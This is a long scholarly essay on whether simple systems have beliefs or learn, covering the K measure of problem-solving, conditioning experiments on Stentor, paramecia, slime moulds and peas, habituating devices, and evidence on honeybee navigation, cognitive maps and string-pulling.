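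The second case is a planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. In experiments by Emmons-Bell and colleagues, barium chloride destroyed the heads of about 83 per cent of worms within 72 hours. By day 37 the worms had grown new heads that tolerated the chemical. About 2,700 of the worms' gene transcripts differed in activity between the new heads and normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose the worm had to find the right ten genes among these 2,700, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 3.2 million seconds, so *K* is about 21.

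This number depends almost entirely on the assumptions behind the random search. If the worm needed the right five genes instead of ten, the same calculation would give a *K* of about 8.6. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million did, a random search would find one about a million times sooner, and *K* would fall by 6. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their assumptions conservative and say that *K* is only as good as the random search used for comparison. They argue that having to state these assumptions is an advantage of the measure.

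It is also unclear which facts about a system count as limits on its moves and which count as its strategy. A dropped stone reaches the ground much sooner than it would by moving at random, which would give it a high *K*. We can avoid this by saying that gravity rules out the stone's other moves, so a random search would reach the ground just as fast. But a complete account of an amoeba's chemistry might rule out most of its other moves too. Unless we have an independent reason to treat the chemistry as the amoeba's strategy and gravity as a limit on the stone, we cannot use *K* to tell which of them is solving a problem.

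Even a reliable *K* would measure a system's success, not whether its states represent anything. Chis-Ciure and Levin concede that search efficiency is not automatically cognition in Adams's sense, and they argue separately that planarians have representations. After a treatment that changes the pattern of voltages across its body, a planarian can still have one head but regrow with two if it is later cut. They conclude that the pattern represents the body the worm should build after an injury, not the body it has now. This is better evidence of representation than a high *K*, because the pattern and the current body can differ. But a critic could still say that the pattern only causes the second head to grow, as a preset switch might.

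### When a useful description is true

Even if everyone agreed on a language and a list of descriptions, and the agent description of some system was clearly the best, whether the system has beliefs would still depend on what belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which anything we can suitably interpret as having certain beliefs has them, from a supplemented version, on which it must also meet some further condition. Dennett requires the interpretation to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. The comparison of agents and devices tests only part of this requirement, because Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance (treating the system as an artifact), which most people use to predict what a thermostat will do.

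*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes the weaker claim that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of describing AI systems as agents is at least good evidence that they are agents. The strength of this evidence depends on how often such descriptions are useful but false. For example, the electrician's rule that lightning wants the best way to ground is short and makes good predictions, so it might score well against a mechanical description of each strike. If so, anyone who denies that lightning has desires must also require more than a high score before attributing desires to other systems.

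*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that adopting the intentional stance means giving up objective measurement of goal-directedness. This is too strong if it means the results are arbitrary. Once an observer has chosen an interpretation, whether a machine's states update consistently with it is a fact about the machine.

Researchers have not agreed on which question to ask. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as still to be found, and calls for definitions that could also show that an AI system has neither. Searle would add that none of these calculations depends on what the system is made of. If belief requires the causal powers of a brain, two systems could get the same score on every test even though only one has beliefs.

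## Learning experiments on single cells and plants

Researchers in basal cognition, the field in which Chis-Ciure and Levin work, study which capacities associated with brains also occur without a brain, what mechanisms produce these capacities, and how early they evolved. Their main test is learning. A bacterium may swim towards sugar only because it evolved to do so, but an organism that responds differently because of an earlier event must have kept some trace of that event.

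*Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021) starts by defining learning broadly as any lasting and adaptive change in behaviour that results from experience. This definition also covers growing up and getting hungry, so researchers usually add a claim about what happens inside the organism. Some say learning strengthens associations or connections, while others say it extracts information from experience and stores it for later use. The second view is more relevant to intentionality, because stored information about when food arrives could be wrong, whereas a stronger connection only makes a response more likely.

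The dispute over whether single cells can learn is more than a century old. The physiologist Jacques Loeb explained their behaviour by tropisms, which are unlearned movements towards or away from things such as light and gravity. The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings thought that single cells could learn. In a passage that Money (2026) quotes in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*, Jennings wrote that if amoebas were large animals, we would attribute hunger and desire to them "on precisely the same basis" as to dogs. He was probably right about what people would say, but this is weak evidence that amoebas have desires, since people also say that lightning wants the best way to ground.

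Jennings's own evidence came from *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism. When he kept irritating it, it bent away, then changed the beating of its cilia (tiny hairs), then contracted, and finally let go of its perch. Reynierse and Walsh failed to reproduce this in 1967, but they used a different species. Dexter and colleagues confirmed the behaviour in *S. roeseli* in 2019. The same stimulus produced different responses, so something inside the cell must have changed. But a smoke alarm could also beep, then ring, then call the fire brigade, just by timing how long the smoke lasted.

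### Habituation and fatigue

Most recent work uses a related species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which grows to about a millimetre long. It anchors itself to a surface and filters food from the water. When something disturbs it, it contracts into a ball, which may protect it from a predator but also stops it feeding. If a gentle tap is repeated, fewer and fewer cells contract.

A *Stentor* that stops contracting when tapped might be tired, not habituated. The simplest check is a harder tap, which still makes a habituated cell contract fully, so the cell hasn't lost the ability to contract. In 1969 Wood also found that how much the cells habituated depended on the number and pattern of the taps, not on how often the cells had contracted. If fatigue were the cause, the cells that contracted most should have stopped soonest.

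These checks don't exclude a change in the cell's sensors. If repeated taps made the sensors less sensitive, a gentle tap would have no effect but a hard one would still cause a response. In an animal, researchers can often distinguish a fatigued sense organ from a change in the nervous system. This distinction is much less clear in a single cell, where the change in the sensors may itself be the memory.

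Researchers have usually plotted the share of a group of cells that contracts at each tap. This share falls smoothly, but it would do so even if each cell stopped contracting abruptly, as long as the cells stopped at different taps. Experimenters who followed single cells with machine-delivered taps found that each cell switched in one step from a high probability of contracting to a low one. The same caution applies to the graded view of intentionality, since a smooth trend across many species could hide abrupt changes in particular lineages.

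*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* supports the finding with more data but also limits it. The researchers placed 20 to 30 cells at a time in a dish above a solenoid, an electrical device that tapped it from below. Each cell received 60 taps, spaced one, two or three minutes apart, then rested for one to five hours and received 60 more. The researchers tested 100 cells in each of 12 combinations of timing and recorded 144,000 responses. When the taps were a minute apart, a typical cell's probability of contracting fell abruptly to half its starting value after about 11 taps. With longer gaps the fall was more gradual, so the step depends partly on the timing.

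The timing is also evidence against fatigue. After 60 taps and an hour's rest, cells tapped every minute had regained about 70 per cent of their initial responsiveness, compared with 47 per cent for cells tapped every two minutes and 33 per cent for cells tapped every three minutes. If fatigue had reduced their responses, the cells tapped every minute should have recovered least, because they had the least time to rest between taps.

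In the second series of taps the cells habituated faster, as many animals do. With taps a minute apart and an hour's rest between the series, they took about 36 per cent fewer taps to reach the halfway point. One of the paper's reviewers had long suspected that such cells had not fully recovered from the first series, so their responsiveness had less far to fall. The researchers tested this by plotting how fast each cell's responsiveness was falling against how responsive it still was. If the second series merely continued where the first left off, its curve should retrace part of the first curve. It did not, and the reviewer called the result very strong. *Stentor* therefore seems to have at least two memories of the taps, one that fades as the cell becomes responsive again and a slower one that speeds up relearning. The researchers have agreed to soften their claims about how the slower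 memory fades.

The mechanism is less clear. In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), researchers used two drugs, cycloheximide and puromycin, to stop the cells from making new proteins. Drugs of this kind tend to impair lasting memories in animals, but *Stentor* habituated faster. *No brain required* (2026), UCSF's announcement of the study, emphasises instead that *Stentor* uses molecular machinery like that of human neurons. The two findings are compatible if *Stentor* and neurons use similar molecules in different ways. The similarity gives us little reason to attribute content to the cell, however, because these molecules also have functions unrelated to memory. Calmodulin, for example, which ciliates share with neurons, also helps to control muscle contraction in the gut.

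### Controls for associative learning

To habituate, a cell only has to keep some record of one kind of stimulus. Associative learning is harder to demonstrate. It occurs when the response to one stimulus changes because that stimulus has been paired with another, as when Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a sound that had preceded their meals.

Suppose experimenters repeatedly give cells a weak tap followed by a strong one, and the cells begin to contract at the weak tap. The cells may have learned that the weak tap precedes the strong one, or the strong taps may have made them more responsive in general, which biologists call sensitisation. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by training other groups of cells differently and then testing all the groups with the weak tap.

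| Training | What a similar rise in contractions at the weak tap would suggest |
|---|---|
| Weak taps only | Repeating the weak tap is enough |
| Strong taps only | Strong taps sensitise the cells |
| Both, at unrelated times | The amount of stimulation matters, not the pairing |
| Strong tap just before weak tap | Closeness in time matters, but not order |

If only the cells that received the weak tap just before the strong one show the rise, association is the best explanation.

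Without control experiments, a change in how cells move can be mistaken for learning to escape. Several researchers found that paramecia became faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming down it, and some concluded that the cells had associated their movements with relief from touching the walls. Hinkle and Wood (1994) gave *Stentor* a similar task but put the exit at the top. The cells still swam downwards more and more often, although this no longer helped them escape.

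### Pairing a weak tap with a strong one

In 2026 Samuel Gershman, a cognitive neuroscientist at Harvard, and his colleagues released a preprint reporting associative learning in *Stentor*. The preprint had not yet been peer reviewed, according to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*. The researchers put a few dozen cells in dishes and gave them a weak tap, then a strong tap one second later. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds, about the time a cell takes to extend again after contracting. Over the first ten or so pairs, increasingly many cells contracted at the weak tap, before the strong one. With further pairs, the response declined.

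Naked Science's *Одноклеточный организм проявил способность к сложному обучению* describes a control group that received only weak taps and hardly contracted. In Gershman's interpretation, the cells first learned to treat the weak tap as a warning and then habituated to the whole procedure.

The control shows that weak taps alone don't produce the rise, but sensitisation by the strong taps could still explain both the rise and the decline. Animals often respond more to the first few repetitions of a strong stimulus and less to later ones, because sensitisation builds up quickly and habituation then overtakes it. A better comparison would be cells that received strong taps alone, or strong and weak taps at unrelated times, and were also tested with the weak tap.

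Naked Science also reports that the effect was weaker when more time passed between the weak tap and the strong one. This may be better evidence of association than the control is. Suppose the pairs always begin 45 seconds apart. A strong tap one second after the weak one leaves 44 seconds before the next weak tap, while a strong tap ten seconds after it leaves only 35. Sensitisation fades with time, so the cells should contract more after the shorter wait. If they contract less, sensitisation alone is a poor explanation. This argument fails if the experimenters also lengthened the time between pairs.

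Reversing the order of the taps is hard with this organism because one second after a strong tap, the cell has already contracted into a ball, and experimenters could not see whether it responded to a weak one. They would have to train the cells in the reversed order, let them extend, and then test them with weak taps alone.

### Gelber's paramecia

In the 1950s, the psychologist Beatrice Gelber claimed to have conditioned single cells. She tested whether *Paramecium aurelia*, which eats bacteria, would learn to approach a wire that had carried them. She dipped a wire into a culture of paramecia for 15 seconds at a time, and on every third trial she coated it with bacteria first. When she later dipped in a clean wire, more paramecia clung to it than before the training. According to The Scientist's *Infographic*, she ran two controls, one with no wire or food during the training period and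 one with only a bare wire. Neither group learned to approach the wire.

Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, objected that the paramecia had learned nothing and were gathering to feed on bacteria the wire had left behind. He took samples from the culture after training and found many more bacteria near the wire than far from it. Gelber replied that she had stirred the culture between trials, and that Jensen had used a far higher concentration of bacteria than she had. Jensen said that her stirring wasn't thorough enough. He also objected to her comparing a paramecium to a hungry dog, because he thought it fed more like an earthworm that blunders into food-rich soil. One commentator noted that the earthworm was a poor choice, since worms can learn.

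Katz and Deterline (1958) obtained Gelber's basic result, but it disappeared when they stirred the culture vigorously just before the test. They attributed this to the stirring having dispersed leftover bacteria. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* offers another explanation. In animals, a signal loses its effect if food becomes just as common without it. Stirring spread bacteria through the culture, so the paramecia may have stopped responding to the wire because it no longer indicated where food was.

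This is possible, but in the short time between the stirring and the test, the paramecia would have had to change what they had learned. The leftover bacteria explain the same result without any learning. A better reply to Jensen is Gelber's finding that trained paramecia didn't approach the wire in the dark. If they had been following chemicals from leftover bacteria, darkness should have made little difference. She could have settled the matter more directly by moving the trained cells to clean fluid before the test.

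The 2021 paper concludes that Gelber's experiments convincingly demonstrated conditioning. That seems too strong for her wire experiments alone, because neither of her two main controls exposed the cells to bacteria without the wire. Hennessey and colleagues (1979) provide better support. They taught paramecia to avoid a vibration, and the learning lasted up to 24 hours. Cells did not learn when the vibration and the unpleasant stimulus came at unrelated times. But other experiments with shock or heat gave inconsistent results. Gershman told The Scientist, in *Can single cells learn*, that the idea "still doesn't go down well" with some *Paramecium* biologists.

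James McConnell, one of the few reviewers sympathetic to Gelber, reported conditioning flatworms. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* describes later experiments that paired light with shock and could not reproduce such learning. The researchers also tried stimuli better suited to a flatworm's senses. In 18 worms trained with dim ultraviolet light followed by a shock, responses changed by an average of −0.07 per block of training, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to +0.08. Flatworms have brains, so a missing nervous system doesn't explain the failure. The result suggests that we shouldn't rely on an old report of conditioning until someone has reproduced it.

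### Amoebas, slime moulds and peas

Researchers have also reported conditioning in amoebas, which normally crawl towards the negative pole of an electric field. The experimenters placed a chemical that attracts amoebas at the positive pole while the field was on. Afterwards, many crawled towards the positive pole when the field was on without the chemical. Money compares them to shoppers drawn to a bakery by the smell of bread, which fits the training better than the test, since the chemical was absent from the test. To show that the pairing caused the reversal, experimenters need to compare these amoebas with others that received the field and the chemical at different times.

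The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei that can spread over several centimetres. Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам* lists it with *Stentor* among the single-celled organisms known to habituate. In the best-known experiments, slime moulds had to cross a strip of jelly containing quinine or caffeine to reach food. They crossed slowly at first, but after several days they were almost as fast as on plain jelly. Slime moulds that had got used to quinine still crossed caffeine jelly slowly, so they hadn't simply become less sensitive to everything.

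A slime mould also absorbs some of what it crawls over, and later work with salt suggests that the absorbed salt itself acts as the memory. This could still count as habituation, since an earlier encounter changes a later response, but the absorbed salt is a different kind of trace from a record in a nervous system. Not every trace of a past event is a memory of it, since clothes can smell of smoke from last night's fire and nobody thinks they remember the fire.

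Plants have given weaker results. Experimenters have tried to condition them since the 1960s, and most either failed or lacked the controls to exclude other explanations. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported the most convincing success, with pea seedlings growing in Y-shaped tubes. For three days a fan blew from one arm before a light came on, in the same arm for some seedlings and in the opposite arm for others. When tested with the fan alone, most seedlings grew towards the arm where the light would have come on during training. Wind alone had no such effect on untrained seedlings. Using both arrangements was a good control, because if wind simply attracted or repelled peas, both groups should have responded to the fan in the same way.

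In 2020 another researcher repeated the experiment with more seedlings, scored the results without knowing how each had been trained, and did not find the effect. Gagliano and colleagues replied that the protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. With one positive result and one failed replication, we don't have good evidence that peas can be conditioned. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's case for plant cognition relies mainly on how roots respond to several cues together, so this doesn't refute it.

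### Circuits, transistors and droplets

Very simple devices can habituate, showing a response that declines with repetition and recovers after rest. One example is a leaky, initially empty tank in which each tap adds one litre of water and half the water drains away before the next tap. If the chance of a response is 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the number of litres in the tank when a tap arrives, the chances for the first four taps are 1, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.53, and they level off at 0.5. If the taps stop, the tank drains and the chance climbs back towards 1.

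The tank doesn't do everything that *Stentor* does. Rapid taps leave it fuller than slow ones, so it recovers more slowly after rapid taps, whereas *Stentor* recovers faster. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* explains that a chain of such units with different leak rates can reproduce the faster recovery. More detailed experiments can therefore exclude the simplest mechanisms, but those that remain are still simple.

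*Engineering Basal Cognition* takes this approach with genes, presenting minimal genetic circuits for habituation, sensitisation and the advantage of spaced over massed training, which means learning more when training sessions are further apart. Gelber had found the same advantage in paramecia, which remembered the wire three hours later only if she had spread out their training. She regarded this as a parallel with learning in animals. If a few interacting genes can produce the effect, the parallel is weaker evidence that paramecia are sophisticated.

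Conditioning doesn't require life either. In *Gate Metal‐Driven Sensing and Memory Bifunctionality in Intrinsically Stretchable Organic Electrochemical Transistors*, engineers ran a version of Pavlov's experiment on a transistor with two inputs. They called voltage pulses at one input the bell and pulses at the other the food, and measured how the transistor's current response to the bell changed as they paired the two. They also compared the effects of bell alone, food alone and both together. Even movement towards a goal can have a purely physical cause. Chemists have made oil droplets that travel through a small maze to acid at the exit. The acid makes the surface tension uneven, which pulls the droplet along.

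One response is that neither these devices nor single cells really learn. Adams would say that biologists use "learn" metaphorically here, while the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that such words can be literal. But a simple explanation of an ability doesn't show that the ability is absent. Hearts pump blood even though a mechanical pump can move fluid by a simple mechanism. If learning is a lasting and useful change due to experience, *Stentor* learns. Whether the transistor does too depends only on whether anything can be useful to it.

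The devices show that habituation and conditioning can occur without any state that we have independent reason to call a representation. Someone who thinks that conditioning is enough for content must either attribute content to the transistor or identify a relevant difference between the transistor and the cell. Millikan could point to natural selection, which favoured ciliates that contracted when a predator came near but never acted on the transistor. Sims could point to metabolism. These answers rely on where an organism came from or what it is, so more conditioning experiments of the same kind would not support them.

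### From learning to content

Suppose the pairing result survives review and the right controls. If a trained *Stentor* then contracts after a weak tap and no strong tap follows, we could say that it wrongly anticipated one. This would be misrepresentation on Sims's account, because the cell has picked up a regularity that then failed. Some teleosemanticists would also say that learning can establish functions, since they count natural processes of selection other than evolution. The content would then depend on the cell's own history as well as its ancestors'.

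But we could also say that the pairing lowered the cell's threshold for contracting at weak taps. On this description, the cell contracts needlessly, but none of its states is false. The experiment shows only that the cell's response changed. Gershman notes that even the name "associative learning" assumes a theory, because it implies that an animal responds to the signal as a result of forming an association.

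Timing could help decide between these descriptions. An animal that has learned that a puff of air follows a tone after a fixed interval blinks at about the right moment, and blinks later if it was trained with a longer interval. Work on Purkinje cells, a type of neuron in the cerebellum, suggests that a single cell can store such an interval. If a *Stentor* trained with longer intervals delayed its contraction to match, a lower threshold would not explain the delay. We would then have a reason to say that the cell stored the length of the interval, and it could store this length incorrectly.

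In another test, experimenters could train cells to contract at a light that precedes a strong tap, then give them strong taps without the light until they stopped contracting. If the cells also stopped contracting at the light, their response to the light would depend on their current response to the tap it signalled. If they still contracted at the light, it had probably become just another trigger. Experimenters use similar tests on rats to find out whether they anticipate a particular outcome.

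Even if *Stentor* passed both tests, it would not meet Bennett's condition for belief, because a few kinds of signal would still lead to one kind of movement. Passing also would not show that the cell has the kind of constancy mechanism Burge requires. The cell could also stop contracting once the signal no longer preceded a strong tap, but Davidson would say that its behavior had changed without the cell having any idea that it had been mistaken.

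These limits may be partly due to the methods. Psychologists designed conditioning experiments for animals that can see, move about and respond in many ways, while an anchored *Stentor* has few responses that an experimenter can easily count. The organisers of a November 2026 workshop listed in McGivernLab's *Events* consider it an open question whether such experiments can simply be carried over to microorganisms. So a cell's failure in a test designed for rats would be weak evidence that it lacks the capacity being tested.

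Learning isn't necessary for content either, at least on most of the conditions proposed so far. Burge's and de Souza Filho's conditions concern how a system's sensory states arise and how it uses them, and Bennett's concerns how varied the mechanisms behind its behaviour are. An animal that recognised predators from birth, from any angle and in any light, and escaped them in many ways, could satisfy all three conditions without learning anything about predators.

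## Navigation and problem-solving experiments on insects

An anchored *Stentor* has too few responses to test conditions such as Bennett's well, but a foraging insect has many more. A honeybee finds food using the sun, landmarks and the dances of other bees, and what it looks for depends on what the hive lacks. The philosopher Carruthers, in *On Being Simple Minded* (2004), argues that bees and ants literally have beliefs and desires, and therefore have minds.

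He asks for more than Dennett, who requires only that we can usefully describe an insect as a rational agent. The insect must also contain belief states and desire states that differ in kind. These states must have parts that stand for things such as nectar or the hive, and the parts must affect how the states combine to produce action. This is a claim about internal organisation, so behavioural experiments can support it only by making simpler kinds of organisation less plausible.

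### Two architectures

Carruthers contrasts two ways an animal might work. In the simpler architecture, the animal's bodily state and perceptions trigger an innate or learned routine, and perception then guides the details. For example, a butterfly ready to lay eggs can land neatly on a leaf without believing anything about leaves. In the belief-desire architecture, perception produces beliefs, bodily needs and circumstances produce desires, and a belief and a desire together select an action.

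Suppose a bee knows of nectar to the north and water to the east, and has flown north all morning. When the hive overheats, the bee flies east for water to cool it. On the belief-desire account, a new desire has combined with an old belief. But a bee with a fixed routine for fetching water could do the same, so one such flight is weak evidence that bees have beliefs and desires. Carruthers's case depends on the number of combinations, because he thinks any of a bee's goals can in principle combine with any of its stored information to produce behaviour that the bee has never shown before. A bee with ten goals and a hundred remembered places would have 110 stored states but a thousand possible combinations.

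Switching between routines doesn't meet Carruthers's standard. Some male crickets sing to attract females, while others wait silently near a singer and intercept approaching females. A silent male may start singing if a nearby singer disappears. Carruthers thinks an innate routine could include this switch, just as a thermostat's design includes switching the heat on and off.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson set a stricter standard. He held that an animal acts on beliefs and desires only if it represents what its actions cause, as rats seem to do when they stop working for a food that has made them ill. Carruthers replies that a bee can reach nectar by representing where the nectar is, without representing that flying causes the bee to get there.

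### The digger wasp

The best-known evidence that insects only follow routines is a story about *Sphex*, a digger wasp that stocks its burrow with paralysed crickets. The wasp drags a cricket to the entrance, leaves it there, goes in alone as if to check the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. Carruthers repeats the usual claim that an experimenter can make the wasp do this indefinitely.

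Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex Story*, traced the anecdote of the endlessly looping *Sphex* wasp to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre and showed that later writers left out much of what Fabre had seen. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket about forty times, and the wasp checked the burrow every time. But at another colony, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. The endless loop therefore isn't typical of all *Sphex* wasps, which makes it poor evidence about insects in general. The result doesn't show that the wasps at the second colony had beliefs about the burrow, since a routine might drop a step that has just been repeated.

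Carruthers gives another example of rigidity. An Australian digger wasp builds a tower with a bell on top to keep parasitic wasps away from her eggs, and she stops building the tower when it is three times the length of her body. If an experimenter then buries it in sand, making it useless, she still carries on with the next stage. In *Invertebrate Minds* (2007), Carruthers accepts that this wasp builds by a fixed sequence of routines but denies that insects navigate in the same way. People also sneeze by a fixed routine, but that isn't evidence of how they plan a journey.

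### Finding the way home

Many insects navigate by dead reckoning, keeping a running record of the distance and direction of each part of a journey. An ant that walks 30 m east and then 40 m north is 50 m from its nest. If it has kept a good record, it can return along a straight line that it has never walked. The Tunisian desert ant does this using the pattern of polarised light in the sky as a compass. Carruthers denies that this is conditioning, because the ant has to combine its latest movement with everything before it.

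Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, showed that desert ants measure distance by something like counting steps. Ants walked 10 m from their nest to a feeder. The experimenters then glued stilts to the legs of some ants and shortened the legs of others before letting them return. Ants with normal legs began searching for the nest after about 10 m, ants on stilts after about 15 m, and ants with shortened legs after about 6 m.

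The ants on stilts seem to misrepresent where the nest is. They combine their step count with compass directions to get a position, walk there, and then search for the nest. We could also say that they repeated the right number of steps, much as McCarthy's candle-heated thermostat was right about its own sensor, but a record of steps alone doesn't explain why they search where they do.

Experimenters can also move an insect to test what it has stored. Suppose they catch a bee as it is about to leave a feeder 300 m east of its hive, carry it in a dark box to a point 400 m north of the hive, and release it. If the bee follows the homeward vector (a distance and a direction) it had stored at the feeder, it will fly 300 m west and end up 500 m from the hive. If it recognises the release point and locates it on a mental map, it will instead fly 400 m south to the hive.

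Flying straight home doesn't prove that the bee has a map. It might see a tall tree near the hive, or it might have learned on an earlier flight that home is 400 m south of a landmark near the release point. A flight from the release point straight to the feeder, 500 m away and about 37° east of south, would be stronger evidence because the bee may never have flown that route, but it could still work out the route without a map by adding two vectors: 400 m south from the landmark to the hive, and 300 m east from the hive to the feeder.

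### Whether bees have a map

In 1986 James Gould reported that bees released at an unfamiliar point flew directly to a feeder they had visited, if there was a prominent landmark near the release point. Other researchers had trouble repeating this. Fred Dyer (1991) found that bees took such shortcuts only from a place where they could see landmarks they knew from their trips to the feeder. When they could not see those landmarks, they flew in the compass direction that would have been right if nobody had moved them.

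Randolf Menzel and colleagues later obtained better data with harmonic radar, which can track a single bee carrying a tiny antenna. They caught bees that were about to set out for a feeder and released them elsewhere. According to Carruthers, the bees first flew the vector they had been about to fly, then looped around as if lost, and finally flew straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then to the hive. He takes the direct flights to the feeder as strong evidence of a map, because the bees had to work out a new route from wherever they were. But if a bee reached a landmark that it associated with a homeward vector, it could have worked out the route without a map by adding that vector to the one from the hive to the feeder.

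In 2014 Cheeseman and colleagues tried to rule out one alternative to a map by disrupting the bees' compass. Bees need an internal clock to find directions from the sun, because the sun moves across the sky. The researchers set this clock back with an anaesthetic. After release, the bees first flew in the wrong direction but then got home about as well as untreated bees. The researchers concluded that the bees had used a map. Cheung and colleagues replied that the bees could have used the shape of the skyline instead. A bee that remembers how the horizon looks from the hive can approach home by moving so that the view better matches its memory, without knowing where anything else is.

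Other experiments use the waggle dance, which a returning honeybee performs to indicate where food is. She runs through the middle of a figure of eight on a vertical surface in the dark hive. The angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the length of the run indicates distance. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, caught bees that had followed a dance for a feeder they had never visited, and released them at other sites. If the dance conveys only an instruction to fly a certain distance in a certain direction, the bees should have flown that vector from the release site. But radar showed that their flights and later searches were biased towards the feeder's real position.

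This is good evidence that a bee can learn from a dance where something is, as well as which way to fly. It doesn't show that the bee has a map, because the same addition of vectors could explain the result. Barbara Webb (2019), in *The internal maps of insects*, argues that dead reckoning, remembered vectors and remembered views together could explain most of what looks like map use. Menzel and his colleagues still think that a map explains the radar tracks better. To decide between these explanations, experimenters need bees to take a new route between two places without a vector or useful view to connect them. It is hard to show that a bee lacks both if it has flown freely around its hive.

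Whether bees have maps or only vectors matters less for belief than it seems to. Even if a bee only adds a vector from a landmark to a vector from a dance, it combines two pieces of information acquired at different times and by different means, either of which could be wrong. Carruthers accordingly claims that his argument works in both cases.

### The lake experiment

One experiment seemed to show that bees also check what they learn from dances against what they already know. Gould and his colleagues trained one group of bees to visit a feeder on a boat in the middle of a lake and another to visit a feeder on the shore, the same distance from the hive. When the experimenters made the sugar solution at both feeders much stronger, both groups danced. Many bees that followed the dances flew to the shore, but none flew to the boat. More bees came to the boat as the experimenters moved it towards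 the far shore, so the bees weren't simply reluctant to cross water. They seemed to have compared the location indicated by the dance with a mental map and rejected it because it was in the middle of a lake.

Carruthers reports that Srinivasan and colleagues later found the same thing by accident while studying how bees measure distance. But when Wray and colleagues (2008) repeated the comparison deliberately in *Honeybees do not reject dances for 'implausible' locations*, bees responded to dances for a feeder on a lake as readily as to dances for one on land.

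Some bees may have failed to reach the boat because of how bees measure distance. They seem to judge how far they have flown by how much scenery passes beneath them. Smooth water provides little to see, so a bee returning from the boat may indicate a shorter distance in her dance than she flew, and the bees that follow it will search too close to the hive. This doesn't easily explain why more bees came as the boat neared the far shore, although they may have found the feeder more easily there for other reasons. Given the failed replication, the lake experiment is weak evidence that bees reject implausible information. Bees could still have beliefs without rejecting such information, since people often follow directions without checking them against a map.

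### Combining places with goals

Carruthers relies more on something that nobody disputes, which is that a bee can use the same information to fly out and to fly back. He sets this out as two short pieces of practical reasoning:

| Belief about the food | Belief about itself | Desire | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar is 200 m north of the hive | It is at the hive | Nectar | Fly 200 m north |
| Nectar is 200 m north of the hive | It is at the nectar | The hive | Fly 200 m south |

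To use the first belief to fly home, the bee has to swap the positions of "nectar" and "hive" and reverse the direction. Carruthers infers that the belief has parts and that the bee's reasoning depends on how they are arranged.

A sceptic can explain the outward flight more simply. The dance doesn't indicate what the food is, and a bee that follows it finds out by tasting what the dancer is carrying. The taste of nectar might trigger a routine for flying in the indicated direction, without the bee representing that there is nectar at a certain place. Carruthers replies that bees don't dance for rich food that is too far away and don't respond to other bees' dances for it, so they must combine information about how good the food is and how far away it is.

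This reply shows that two kinds of information affect one decision, but not that the bee has a structured belief. Suppose one signal in a bee's brain grows stronger with the sweetness of the food, and a second signal reduces the first as distance increases. If the bee dances only when the combined signal is above some level, it will not dance for nectar that is too far away, even though no part of that signal stands for nectar or for a place.

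An observation by the biologist Thomas Seeley is harder to explain in this way. When a feeding site ran out late in the day, most of the bees that had used it stayed in the hive the next morning and watched dances. They ignored dances for other sites, but when a bee danced for their old site, they flew there. Carruthers suggests that each bee remembered there had been nectar at the site and updated this to a belief that there was nectar there now. A simpler possibility is that a match between the danced vector and a remembered one triggers the flight. The bee then need not represent past and present, but it still needs a lasting record of one particular place.

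Carruthers also considers whether bees might have a separate system for each kind of behaviour, with no central beliefs or desires. He calls this wildly implausible because a bee would need at least five such systems, for scouting, returning to the hive, dancing, revisiting food and following dances. Each would have to repeat the same calculations of distance and direction, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. But evolution could have avoided the duplication by giving several routines access to one navigation system, which is also compatible with the discovery of neurons that act as a compass in insect brains. Such a bee would have a store of information about places that it could use for several purposes, which is already close to what Carruthers means by belief and more than a thermostat or a trained *Stentor* has.

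### Strings, balls and gaps

Bees evolved to navigate, so their success at it may reflect a specialised ability and nothing more general. Experiments on problems that bees don't meet in nature help test this. Alem and colleagues (2016), in *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling in an Insect*, put artificial flowers containing sugar water under a transparent sheet. A bumblebee could reach the sugar water only by pulling a string attached to the flower. Only 2 of 110 untrained bees worked out how to do this, but 23 of 40 learned when the experimenters trained them in small steps. About 60 per cent of the bees that had watched a trained bee from behind a screen then pulled the string themselves.

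Alem and colleagues didn't conclude that the bees understood how the strings worked. Watching another bee may have drawn the observer bees to the right end of the string, where they could learn the rest by trial and error. In later work, bumblebees preferred a string connected to a flower over one with a gap in it. But they seem to have preferred the string that looked more like those from training, which doesn't require understanding what a connection does.

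In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, Loukola and colleagues (2017) trained bumblebees to roll a small ball to the centre of a platform for sugar water. They then compared three groups of ten bees. Bees that had watched another bee move the ball succeeded in 99 per cent of trials. Bees that had seen the ball move by itself, pulled by a hidden magnet, succeeded in 78 per cent. Bees that had seen no demonstration succeeded in 34 per cent.

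During the demonstrations, the experimenters glued down the two balls nearest the centre, so the demonstrator always moved the third, which was farthest away. When the observer bees could move any of the balls, they usually took the nearest, even when it was a different colour from the one they had seen moved. This makes pure imitation unlikely. The bees may have learned that the aim was to get a ball to the centre, or only that balls and the centre were worth approaching, since a bee near the centre would tend to meet the nearest ball first. We would need further tests to show that they had the result in mind.

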